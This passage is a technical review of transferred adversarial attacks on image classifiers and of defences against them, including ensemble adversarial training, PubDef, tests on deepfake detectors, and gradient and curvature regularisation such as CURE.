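The method in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) won both attack contests. Its entry in the contest for causing any wrong label attacked eight networks at once, including Kurakin's model and all three ensemble-trained ones. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) reports that this attack succeeded on an average of 66.4% of pictures across three leading defences and three baseline networks. One of the baselines was undefended, which raises the average. Even so, a real attacker would pick an attack like this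 one, and the contest's average scores are a poor guide to how well a defence would resist it.

### How later attacks transfer better

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares computing a perturbation to training a model. The source model corresponds to the training data, and the target model corresponds to the test data. Plain multi-step attacks transfer poorly because they overfit the source model, just as a model can overfit its training data. The attacks that defeated ensemble adversarial training each reduce this overfitting.

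Momentum does so by combining the gradients from successive steps:

gₜ₊₁ = μ·gₜ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) )

The gradient comes from the source model at xₜ. Dividing it by ‖∇ₓL‖₁, the sum of its entries' absolute values, gives each step a comparable weight, and μ sets how much of the previous total to keep. The winning competition entry used μ = 1, which adds up the scaled gradients. If one pixel's scaled entries over four steps are 0.3, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.2, a plain multi-step attack moves the pixel up, down, up and down, and it ends where it started. With momentum, the running totals are 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, so the pixel moves up every time. Adding up the gradients cancels some of the effect of the source model's local curvature.

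Input transformations average over versions of the picture. In the diverse-input attack, the attacker randomly resizes and pads the picture before computing a gradient, so that the perturbation cannot depend on exactly where each pixel falls in the source network. The translation-invariant attack averages the gradient over shifted copies. For shifts of up to s pixels each way, that would take (2s+1)² gradients, or 225 for s = 7. The attack approximates the average by computing one gradient and blurring it:

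xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓL) )

Here W is a small grid of weights and ∗ is the blurring operation. This attack was designed to evade adversarially trained models by making the perturbation depend less on which parts of the picture the source network uses. A scaling attack does something similar with copies of the picture whose pixel values are halved, quartered and so on.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, changed how the gradient passes back through the source network. A ResNet consists of blocks, each of which adds a computed change f(z) to its input z. The unchanged z travels along a skip connection. Over three blocks, the chain rule gives a product with one factor per block, and their attack multiplies the computed part of each factor by γ, a number between 0 and 1:

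(1 + γ·f₃′)(1 + γ·f₂′)(1 + γ·f₁′)

Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary gradient. With γ = 0.5, the part that passes through all three computed changes keeps an eighth of its weight, while the part that uses only skip connections keeps all of it. Lowering γ needs no extra computation. On attacks from a 152-layer ResNet against an undefended Inception v3, it raised PGD's success rate from 26.6% to 57.2%. Wu and colleagues believe that skip connections carry low-level information about the picture that different networks share.

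### The fall to 22% accuracy

They also attacked the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2, using either one source network or three together (a 34-layer ResNet, a 152-layer ResNet and a 201-layer DenseNet, a related design with many more skip connections). These are the success rates with a budget of 16/255:

| Attack | From the 152-layer ResNet | From three networks |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 7.0% | 23.5% |
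| Momentum | 16.1% | 39.3% |
| Diverse input | 17.3% | 46.4% |
| Skip-gradient | 20.0% | 51.2% |
| Translation-invariant | 38.2% | 66.2% |
| Translation-invariant and skip-gradient | 44.0% | 77.8% |

The 2017 evaluation also included PGD from a single source, which rarely succeeded in either test. Each technique more than doubled PGD's success rate from that source. Using three sources improved every attack, though it had not helped in the 2017 test. The combined attack succeeded even more often against the two ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks, at rates of 87.7% and 85.1%.

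In their April 2020 note, Tramèr and colleagues report that this attack cut their most robust model's accuracy to 22%, an error rate of 78%. This is not strictly comparable with the earlier error rate of 27.0%, because Wu and colleagues used only images that all their source networks classified correctly, but that difference is far too small to explain the increase.

The same note says that ensemble adversarial training still improves robustness to the new attacks. This holds when comparing the strongest attack on each model, but not for every attack. A combination of diverse inputs and skip gradients fooled an undefended Inception ResNet v2 on 88.3% of pictures, about ten points more than the strongest attack on the defended one. However, the translation-invariant attack from three networks fooled the undefended model on 56.8% of pictures and the ensemble-trained one on 66.2%. Wu and colleagues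 ran 20 steps against defended models and 10 against undefended ones, which may account for some of the gap, but both Inception v3 networks show the same reversal.

The theorem's condition allows for this failure. Under PGD from the same three networks, the ensemble-trained model lost 23.5% of pictures, compared with 53.9% for the undefended one. Under the translation-invariant attack, the ensemble-trained model did worse than the undefended one, so the new attack was not just a stronger version of the old ones. The size of the fall also suggests that the attacks differed. If the theorem's other two terms were small, an error rate that rose by about 50 points would require a discrepancy of about 0.5 between the training attacks and the new one. The theorem still held, but by 2020 its condition no longer described the attacks that people were using. Meeting that condition requires training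 on a wider range of attacks. PubDef, a later method, does this by training against attacks from publicly available models.

The competition's other leading defences did no better. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) combined momentum, scaled and shifted copies, and random resizing in one attack built on four undefended networks. The attack succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six defences, including the top three from 2017.

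By April 2020, multi-step adversarial training had superseded ensemble adversarial training. According to the April 2020 note, multi-step training was the state of the art against both white-box and transferred attacks for a fixed type of perturbation. It does not require guessing which source model an attacker will use.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the three ensemble-trained networks to test new attacks. Zhang and colleagues proposed an attack that looks for perturbations in flat regions of the source's loss, where the loss stays high under small further changes to the picture. They tested it on 1,000 pictures from the 2017 competition with a perturbation budget of 16/255, using one undefended source network at a time. Depending on the source, the attack fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 on 44.7% to 57.1% of pictures and the two ensemble-trained Inception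 v3 networks on 59.3% to 75.3%.

These rates are lower than the 78% reached in 2020, but the 2020 attack used three source networks. With only one source, the strongest 2020 attack reached 44.0% against Inception ResNet v2, so a one-source attacker now does about as well or somewhat better. The comparison is rough because the pictures and sources differ and the figures come from the attack's own developers.

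Ensemble training still greatly lowers the success rate of attacks that were not adapted to it. With Inception v3 as the source model, an older method, reverse adversarial perturbation, fooled the undefended Inception ResNet v2 on 80.1% of images and the ensemble-trained version on 8.3%. The new attack fooled them on 95.4% and 50.9% of images, respectively.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes the denoising method behind the winning defence of 2017. With ResNet-50 as the only source model, I-FGSM got past this method on 5.9% of images, the momentum attack on 17.9%, and GRA, a more recent gradient-averaging attack, on 73.6%.

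## Choosing which models to train against

Ensemble adversarial training failed against later attacks because those attacks differed too much from the ones used in training. The original method gave little guidance on which static models to use, beyond choosing different architectures. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) studied that choice and found that three or four source models can be enough if they were trained in different ways. This result depends on a narrow definition of the attacker.

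### An attacker who only has public models

Sitawarin and colleagues call their threat model "transfer attack with public models". The attacker can download every public model for the task, see its weights and run any known attack on it. The attacker cannot train or fine-tune a network and does not know the target's weights or training set. The attacker may send the target one or more finished adversarial examples, but cannot run a query attack. The defender knows about the same public models.

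The other attacks were left out because a company can limit them without changing its model. Keeping the weights secret prevents white-box attacks. Returning only a label, limiting the number of queries and watching for suspicious patterns all make query attacks harder. In some uses, such as authentication, one failed attempt is enough to expose the attacker. None of these measures prevents a transferred attack.

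The assumption that attackers cannot train a model is harder to defend. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that suitable training data may not be public or training may cost more than the attack would earn. But in the 2016 attacks on Amazon's and Google's classifiers, 800 queries were enough to train a useful source model, so the assumption partly depends on the query limits working. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge on the project's web page that their threat model is weaker than the usual one for transferred attacks. They chose it because they expect the attacks it covers to be the most common, since they are the cheapest to carry out.

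### The game between attacker and defender

An attacker with *s* public models and *a* attack algorithms has only *s* × *a* attacks to choose from. The attacker and defender are therefore playing a finite game, in which the defender wants high accuracy and the attacker wants it low.

In the simple version, the defender trains one model against each attack and chooses which model classifies the attacker's picture. Suppose there are two attacks, and each model classifies 90% of pictures correctly under the attack it trained on and 50% under the other. If the defender always uses the same model, the attacker uses the other attack and accuracy is 50%. If the defender picks a model at random for each picture, accuracy is 70% whichever attack the attacker uses. 70% is the game's value at equilibrium, when neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

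Sitawarin and colleagues played this game on CIFAR-10 with four public models and PGD as the only attack algorithm. They measured the accuracy of four defended models under four attacks, then solved for the best random choices, a standard linear programming problem. The equilibrium accuracy was 73.0%.

The random choice limits the defender, because an attack often meets a model that did not train on it. In the second version of the game, the defender trains one model on a weighted mix of all the attacks:

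min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · L(θ, x + δᵢ, y) ]

Here δᵢ is the perturbation from the i-th combination of source model and algorithm, and πᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1, so the clean picture counts as much as all the attacks together. No known method finds an equilibrium of this game efficiently. But when Sitawarin and colleagues gave the four attacks equal weight, the model correctly classified 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% of pictures under the respective attacks. A single network could learn to resist all four, so there was no need to choose between specialists.

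The loss is close to that of ensemble adversarial training, except that every δᵢ comes from a static model, so the defender can compute all the attacks in advance. To stop the model from memorising particular perturbations, Sitawarin and colleagues made four versions of each attack on each picture, starting from different random points. Using only one version lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.5 points.

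They compared several ways of setting the weights:

- Fixed weights. The model trains on all the attacks equally, or on one attack drawn at random at each step.
- Top-k. Each step uses only the k attacks that currently cause the highest loss. With k = 1, this resembles ordinary adversarial training, except that the maximum is over a short list of attacks instead of every perturbation in the budget.
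- Dynamic weights. Each attack's weight is proportional to a running average of its loss or error rate, so that training spends more effort on the attacks that are doing the most damage.

For the loss-based version of dynamic weights, the running average μᵢ and the weight are:

μᵢ ← (1 − α)·μᵢ + α·L(θ, x + δᵢ, y)

πᵢ = μᵢ / Σⱼ μⱼ

where α sets how quickly the average responds to new losses. The choice hardly mattered on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy ranged from 86.1% to 88.9%, and drawing one attack at random gave 88.6%. On ImageNet it mattered more. Drawing at random gave 58.6%, equal weights gave 62.3% and loss-based dynamic weights gave 63.0%. Sitawarin and colleagues quote both of the last two figures as their ImageNet result. Picking the better loss after seeing the test results may make the method look slightly stronger than it is, but even the worst option (57.3%) was far ahead of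 ordinary adversarial training.

### One source from each kind of training

Training on every public model would be expensive, so the defender needs a way to choose a few. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a source model's training procedure mattered more than its architecture. They sorted public models into four groups:

- normally trained models
- ℓ∞-robust models, which trained on attacks that limit the change to each pixel value
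- ℓ2-robust models, which trained on attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation
- corruption-robust models, which trained to handle damage such as noise or blur that no attacker designed

The defender takes the most robust public model from each of the last three groups, plus any normally trained model. After training against these four sources, the defender tests the resulting model on attacks from every public model. Sitawarin and colleagues replace a source with another model from its group if attacks from that model reduce accuracy significantly more. They made no swaps on CIFAR-10 and one each on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. They used only three sources for each of those last two datasets, because public ℓ2-robust models are hard to find for them.

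They then removed one group at a time on CIFAR-10, and also tried choosing the sources at random. These are the accuracies under the strongest attack, with averages over 30 trained models for each random method:

| Source models used in training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| One from each group, chosen by the rule | 88.6% |
| No normal model | 83.4% |
| No ℓ∞-robust model | 80.6% |
| No ℓ2-robust model | 60.1% |
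| No corruption-robust model | 56.9% |
| A random model from each group | 77.3% |
| Four models drawn at random from all 24 | 62.9% |

Leaving out the corruption-robust model caused a 31.7-point loss, and the strongest attack always came from whichever group was missing. Part of each loss could have come from having three sources instead of four, so Sitawarin and colleagues replaced the missing model with a second one from another group. The pattern remained, but the loss was noticeably smaller for the corruption-robust group, which means the 31.7-point figure overstates how much corruption-robust training itself matters.

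The protection also worked better in one direction than the other. A model trained only against an ℓ2-robust source classified over 80% of images correctly under attacks from the ℓ∞-robust group, but training only against an ℓ∞-robust source gave little protection against attacks from the ℓ2-robust group. Similarly, training against a corruption-robust source protected against attacks from normally trained models. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that attacks from the normal and ℓ∞-robust groups are roughly subsets of those from the corruption-robust and ℓ2-robust groups.

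Increasing the number of source models to 8, 12 or all 24 public models raised robust accuracy by only about 1 point. Tramèr and colleagues also got only a small gain from adding a third static model, but their static models had all had ordinary training, so they were not very diverse by this grouping.

Even when all four groups are covered, the choice of model within each group matters. Choosing at random within each group did 11 points worse than the selection rule. Ignoring the groups and drawing four sources at random does worse, on average, than ordinary adversarial training, at 62.9% compared with 68.8%.

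### Results against 264 attacks

The main test used 24 public models for each dataset, half of them normally trained and half trained for some kind of robustness. They included convolutional networks and transformers, a newer type of architecture. Sitawarin and colleagues ran 11 gradient-based algorithms on each model, including PGD, momentum, diverse inputs, translation invariance and combinations of these, which makes 264 attacks. The table gives the accuracy that each defence kept under the most successful one:

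| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Best white-box adversarial training | 68.8% | 32.8% | 36.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 59.6% | 2.1% | not tested |
| TRS with adversarial training | 66.7% | 39.1% | not tested |
| PubDef | 88.6% | 50.8% | 63.0% |

The adversarially trained models are the most robust ones with the same architecture in RobustBench, a public collection of defended models. PubDef beat them by 18 to 27 points and lost much less clean accuracy. Part of this lead comes from PubDef's narrower task, since it only has to protect the points that attacks from public models reach, while adversarial training is meant to protect every point within the perturbation budget.

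DVERGE and TRS both deploy several models trained to fail on different inputs. DVERGE trains the models on attacks against one another, and TRS also penalises similar or large gradients. On CIFAR-10, neither did better than a single adversarially trained model. Without adversarial training, DVERGE kept only 33.4% accuracy and TRS only 30.1%. DVERGE's very low CIFAR-100 result probably says little about its design, since Sitawarin and colleagues had difficulty training it on anything except CIFAR-10. TRS was the best earlier defence on CIFAR-100, where PubDef beat it by 11.7 points.

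Sitawarin and colleagues also built Frozen TRS, a variant of TRS that trains one model to have gradients unlike those of the fixed public models. It kept 49.9% accuracy under attack, well above ordinary TRS but far below PubDef. If a defender knows which models an attacker will use, training on attacks from those models works much better than trying to make the gradients differ. They did not include ensemble adversarial training among the ensemble-based defences they compared, though doing so would have shown how much of PubDef's success comes from its choice of source models.

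Plain PGD was unexpectedly one of the strongest attack algorithms, even though PubDef had trained on PGD and PGD was the weakest algorithm in Wu and colleagues' 2020 tests. The source models may explain this. The 2020 tests used normally trained networks, whereas half of the source models in the PubDef tests were robust, and the ℓ∞-robust ones tended to produce the strongest attacks. On ImageNet, the strongest attack combined several newer techniques and came from a ResNet-50, the same architecture as the defended model.

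Using several sources at once did not help the attacker either. Sitawarin and colleagues built three groups of four source models, each containing one model from each kind of training, and ran all 11 attack algorithms on each group. PubDef kept 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest of these attacks, compared with 88.6% under the best single-source attack. They combined the models by averaging their scores for each label and left more sophisticated combinations for later work.

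The reported accuracy also assumes that the attacker uses the same source and algorithm for every picture. The threat model allows a few attempts per picture, so an attacker could do better by sending a few versions of each, since only one has to work.

### Attacks that PubDef did not train on

PubDef trained on PGD attacks from three or four source models, so its training included at most 4 of the 264 attacks. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% under the strongest attack used in training and 88.6% under the strongest attack overall. The corresponding figures were 52.6% and 50.8% on CIFAR-100, and 70.6% and 63.0% on ImageNet, where the gap was largest.

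The selection rule slightly weakens the claim about unseen source models, because it tests the defended model on attacks from every public model before settling on the final set. On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, these tests led to a swap in the set, so attacks from the models left out of training still influenced which attacks were used in it. The threat model allows a defender to do this. On CIFAR-10 the tests did not change the set, so that result supports the claim better.

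Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that PubDef resists unseen attacks so well because transferred attacks occupy a small part of the space of possible perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a perturbation can point in 3,072 independent directions. If most transferred attacks lie close to a few of these directions, a model that learns to resist a handful of attacks also learns most of what it needs to resist the others.

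They tested this idea in two ways. First, they measured the cosine similarity between pairs of perturbations of the same picture. It averaged 0.23 within the ℓ∞-robust group, 0.24 within the ℓ2-robust group and 0.17 between the two. These values are high for perturbations with so many entries. Second, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. For the ℓ∞-robust and ℓ2-robust groups, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation.

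This evidence is suggestive but has weaknesses. The component analysis covered only three pictures. Each robust group had four models and 11 algorithms, so its 44 perturbations could span at most 44 directions, however much they differed. About 23% of the perturbation pairs within such a group came from the same source model, which should make them more alike. For normally trained models, where only about 8% of pairs shared a source, the average similarity was 0.04. Yet after training against only one normally trained model, PubDef resisted attacks from that group well. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation does not account for this.

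### Attackers outside the threat model

PubDef gives no protection against an attacker who has its weights. PGD with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%. This rules it out for models that run on customers' devices, where someone could extract the weights.

It is also weak against query attacks. The Square attack changes parts of a picture at random and keeps the changes that lower the target's score for the correct label. Sitawarin and colleagues gave it 1,000 queries per picture on CIFAR-10, then repeated the test with an existing defence that adds random noise to every input:

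| Model | No noise | Less noise | More noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.2% | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| White-box adversarial training | 67.3% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | 8.8% | 75.6% | 79.8% |

With the noise, PubDef did about as well as adversarial training. The paper describes the combination as the most robust of all, but this is true only at the higher noise level, and by less than a point. Almost all of PubDef's resistance to this attack came from the noise. On CIFAR-100 without noise, its accuracy was 0.3%, below the undefended model's 1.8%.

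Hiding PubDef's scores gives it only limited protection, because an attack can still use its labels. With 1,000 queries, a labels-only attack fooled PubDef by changing CIFAR-10 pictures slightly, with the largest pixel change averaging 0.047. The average was 0.154 for the adversarially trained model and 0.028 for an undefended one.

All of these tests limited how much each pixel value could change (an ℓ∞ bound). Sitawarin and colleagues did not examine other kinds of change, so their results are no reason to expect resistance to a rotated picture or a sticker on a road sign.

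Another limitation is that attackers may use private source models. An attacker could collect training data, label it by querying the target and train a new model. Sitawarin and colleagues accept that attacks from such a model might get past PubDef. The attacker could also train a private copy of PubDef, since the method and code are public. None of the 264 attacks in the paper's evaluation came from such a copy, though there is some reason to think it would be an effective source.

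### Defended models as sources

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper presented at a 2026 conference, tested nine attacks on a collection of 181 models. For each attack they used both undefended and defended sources. They took the defended models from RobustBench, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. These are the average error rates, with the defended source of middling robustness:

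| Source model | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Undefended | 77.4% | 14.8% | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 26.8% | 21.3% | 32.4% | 32.6% |

Attacks worked best when the source and target models were both defended or both undefended. Undefended sources were much better than defended ones at fooling undefended models, but they barely affected defended models. The strongest attack from an undefended source raised the error of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.6 points, while the strongest from a defended source raised it by 17.2 points. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* had reported a similar effect in 2017, but only between networks of the same design.

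Fenaux and colleagues point out that papers introducing new transferred attacks usually compute them only on undefended models, which makes defended targets look safer than they are. *TransferBench*, a benchmark for attacks that combine several source models, finds that earlier tests were biased because they did not account for the choice of source and rarely included robust targets. Half of the sources in PubDef's test were robust, so the test largely avoids this problem. The 2017 tests of ensemble adversarial training used undefended holdout networks, apart from one small check between two defended ones.

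More robust source models did not necessarily produce more successful attacks. Fenaux and colleagues ranked the defended CIFAR-10 models by white-box robustness and picked one from each tenth of the list as a source. For all nine attacks, source robustness and attack success had a correlation between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that robustness matters little here, but ten sources are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

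They also asked whether a company should hide that it has defended its model, since an attacker who knows this can choose a matching source. Using their error rates, they compared a game in which both sides choose at the same time with one in which the attacker sees the defender's choice first. Secrecy helped in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by more than 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the algorithm, the benefit was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. To get these benefits, the defender would sometimes have to deploy an undefended model, so secrecy has little practical value in these results.

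### Source diversity on new data

PubDef's test images came from the same datasets as its training images, but a deployed model often receives images from elsewhere. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) found in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* that training on diverse attacks helps much less on such images. They trained five deepfake detectors, which classify images of faces as genuine or AI-altered, on one dataset and tested them on that dataset and a second one. The detectors had different designs, and adversarial examples made up 20% of the training images.

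The attacks were FGSM, PGD and FPBA, which also alters a picture's frequency patterns, all with a budget of 9/255. Serrano and colleagues computed the training attacks either on a detector of the same design or on several designs. The table gives the share of attacked pictures that the detectors got wrong when the attack came from a detector of a different design:

| Attacks used in training | Original dataset | New dataset |
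|---|---|---|
| None | 68.7% | 55.8% |
| PGD, same design | 34.2% | 59.9% |
| PGD, several designs | 14.4% | 54.1% |
| All three, same design | 20.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, several designs | 6.2% | 57.0% |
| FPBA, several designs | 25.9% | 48.9% |

On the original dataset, using more designs and more attacks cut the error rate from 68.7% to 6.2%. On the new dataset, the same detectors did slightly worse than detectors with no adversarial training. The attacks came from the same source detectors in both tests, so the change in pictures was enough to remove the benefit. Serrano and colleagues suspect the detectors had learned the particular patterns the attacks leave on the original dataset's pictures.

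The detectors were less accurate on the new dataset even without an attack, and the error rates include the pictures they would have misclassified anyway. This leaves less room for any defence to show an improvement. Even so, most of the training methods made the detectors more vulnerable or helped only slightly. The best result came from training with FPBA, an attack designed specifically to fool detectors of AI-generated images.

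The detectors also did poorly against attacks they had not trained on, even on the original dataset. When Serrano and colleagues left one of the three attacks out of training, it succeeded on 39% to 40% of pictures. PubDef trained only on PGD and lost much less against ten other algorithms. One possible reason is that these detectors trained on attacks generated from their own design, whereas PubDef used sources from several kinds of training. Even in the tests with several designs, every source detector had trained only on clean pictures, so PubDef would class them all as normal models. A test with robust detectors as sources would show whether PubDef's selection rule helps on new data.

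## Smoothing the loss around each input

Ensemble adversarial training and PubDef train a model to withstand particular attacks, so their protection depends on how closely a future attack resembles the ones used in training. Other training methods add a penalty, or regulariser, on the shape of the loss around each picture, which is meant to keep the loss from rising much anywhere within the perturbation budget. Researchers developed these methods mostly against white-box attacks and rarely tested them on transferred ones.

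### Gradient size and curvature

The input gradient g is the slope of the loss at the picture. Curvature describes how that slope changes as the picture changes. The Hessian H is a table of these changes, with one row and one column for each pixel value. The entry in row i and column j is how fast the slope for pixel value i changes as pixel value j increases. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so its Hessian has more than nine million entries.

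Adding the Hessian to the straight-line formula for the loss gives a closer approximation:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest, ν, is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most sharply.

Smoothness is a limit on curvature across a whole region. A loss is β-smooth if any two pictures x and x′ in the region satisfy:

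‖∇L(x) − ∇L(x′)‖ ≤ β‖x − x′‖

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. If the loss has second derivatives, β is the largest absolute eigenvalue that the Hessian reaches anywhere in the region. A β-smooth loss obeys an exact bound:

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + ‖g‖‖δ‖ + ½β‖δ‖²

The bound holds for every perturbation in the region, whichever source model it came from.

A small gradient and a slowly changing gradient are different properties. The loss can be flat at an input but rise sharply right next to it, which is one way gradient masking arises. The loss can also rise steeply in a straight line, with a large gradient and no curvature.

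Smoothness also keeps the gradient small at a picture that the model classifies confidently and correctly. If the loss is β-smooth and has gradient g at the picture, a step of length ‖g‖/β straight downhill lowers it by at least ‖g‖²/(2β). Since the loss can't fall below zero, the loss at the picture, L(x), must be at least that large, which gives ‖g‖ ≤ √(2β·L(x)). With a loss of 0.02 and β = 4, the gradient can't be longer than 0.4. However, a small gradient at one point puts no limit on β.

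### How curvature brings errors closer

Suppose the model makes an error once its loss has risen by c. With two classes and the usual logarithmic loss, the label changes when the loss reaches ln 2, or about 0.69, so a picture with a loss of 0.05 has c = 0.64. Let g now stand for the length of the gradient, and suppose the gradient points in the direction of highest curvature. A step of length r in that direction raises the loss by gr + ½νr². Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives the smallest step that causes an error:

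r = (√(g² + 2νc) − g) / ν

With g = c = 1, the distance approaches 1 as ν approaches 0, and it is 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.33 at ν = 12.

The formula also shows why reducing the gradient is not enough. If ν is close to 0, cutting g from 1 to 0.1 moves the nearest error from a distance of 1 to 10. At ν = 4, the same cut moves it only from 0.5 to 0.68, and even a gradient of zero would move it only to 0.71.

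Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that this r is a lower bound on the distance to an error when the quadratic approximation holds. Replacing g with the part of the gradient along the direction of highest curvature gives an upper bound. The two bounds are equal when the gradient lies entirely along that direction. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the gradient and that direction averaged 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions, so the formula describes adversarially trained networks better.

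Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, proved a bound that does not need the quadratic approximation. It uses the margin f, the amount by which the right label's score exceeds another label's:

‖δ‖ ≥ max over R > 0 of min{ R, f / (‖∇f‖ + ½R·K_R) }

Here K_R is the highest curvature of f within distance R. As R grows, the first entry in the braces rises and the second falls, so the best R makes them equal. If K_R is the same for every R, setting the two entries equal gives the earlier formula, with the margin in place of c.

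Searching a whole neighbourhood for the highest curvature takes too much computation during training, so Mustafa and colleagues penalised the curvature only at each training picture, along with the gradient. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), this did better than a gradient penalty alone under large perturbations. Under smaller perturbations on Fashion-MNIST, it did worse than adversarial training. Mustafa and colleagues call these results preliminary.

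### Why adversarial training lowers curvature

Adversarial training reduces curvature without any explicit penalty. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18 for 20 more epochs on CIFAR-10, using examples from DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. They then estimated the Hessian's eigenvalues at 100 test images. The original network had very high curvature in a few directions, and the extra training greatly reduced it.

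The extra training also narrowed the gap between accuracy under FGSM and under 20-step PGD. With a budget of 4/255, the ordinary network classified 38.0% of FGSM examples correctly but only 0.2% of PGD examples. After the extra training, these figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. Recomputing the gradient 20 times helps an attacker little if the gradient hardly changes over those steps.

Adversarial training smooths the loss around each input because it lowers the highest loss that an attack can find within the budget. On a confidently classified picture, most of that loss comes from the gradient growing as the attack moves away from the input, so training has to stop the growth. This works only if the training attack finds the points where the loss is high. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained CIFAR-10 networks on PGD with different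 numbers of steps and a budget of 8/255, then measured the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation within the budget. The gap was around 10 for networks trained with one or two steps, which had 0% robust accuracy, and around 0.1 for those trained with four or more, which had about 46%.

These results show that low curvature and robustness occur together, but not that one causes the other. A direct test is to lower the curvature without training on adversarial examples.

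### Penalising the size of the gradient

The oldest regulariser of this kind adds the squared length of the input gradient to the loss:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + λ‖∇ₓL(θ, x, y)‖² ]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Updating the weights requires differentiating a gradient, which takes a second round of backpropagation. Drucker and LeCun introduced this "double backpropagation" in the early 1990s to improve accuracy on ordinary test data.

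If the loss were linear in the input, penalising its gradient g would be equivalent to adversarial training. The worst perturbation of Euclidean length ε would raise the loss by ε‖g‖, so adding ε‖g‖ to the loss would have the same effect as training on the perturbed picture. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) credits Simon-Gabriel and colleagues with proving this equivalence. When the budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, the largest rise is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of g, so *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) penalises the square of that sum in networks that have to resist such attacks.

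Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the gradient penalty against transferred attacks. They trained small networks on MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). For each dataset they compared an undefended network, one with defensive distillation, one trained on FGSM examples and one with the gradient penalty. They generated FGSM examples against each network and tested all four networks on them.

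The network with the gradient penalty was the most accurate on large perturbations computed on the other three networks. The FGSM-trained network sometimes did slightly better at or below ε = 0.3, the perturbation limit used in its training. Different examples fooled these two networks. On SVHN, a network trained with both methods was the most robust.

This evidence favours the penalty, but it comes from an easy test. The transferred attacks in the accuracy comparison took only one step each, and Ross and Doshi-Velez chose λ by accuracy on transferred FGSM examples from a validation set. They did not compare the penalty with multi-step adversarial training. The penalised networks also appeared vulnerable to white-box attacks. Examples computed on them fooled all the other networks, including the defended ones, so smoothing a model can make it a better source of transferred attacks.

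The penalty's main weakness is that it constrains the loss only very near the training images, an earlier criticism that *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) repeats. The distance formula implies the same limitation, because the nearest error stays close if the curvature is high. A small gradient can also hide a weakness, as it did with defensive distillation.

### Comparing gradients at two nearby points

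Curvature regularisation, or CURE, is Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' test of whether low curvature by itself makes a model robust. They wanted to penalise the sum of the Hessian's squared eigenvalues, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z. Computing the whole Hessian would be far too slow, but two gradients are enough to estimate its effect in one direction:

Hz ≈ ( ∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x) ) / h

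The number h sets the distance between the two points. Comparing gradients across a distance also avoids a problem with networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. The scores of such a network are made of linear pieces, so their Hessian is zero inside each piece, and their gradient changes only at the borders between pieces.

Averaging over many directions would still be slow, so CURE uses only the one that FGSM would take, where curvature tends to be high:

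min over θ of E[ L(x) + γ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖² ]

Here z is sign(∇L(x)) scaled to length 1. FGSM training lowers the loss at a point in this direction from x. CURE instead trains the gradient at such a point to match the gradient at x, which penalises the kind of curvature that can make a single-step attack fail.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE to trained networks for 20 passes through CIFAR-10, then tested them against 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. A ResNet-18 reached 36.3% robust accuracy, compared with 43.7% for multi-step adversarial training. A larger network, WideResNet-28×10, reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. On SVHN, against ten-step PGD with a budget of 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% and adversarial training 33%. Without a defence, each of these networks had less than 1% robust accuracy.

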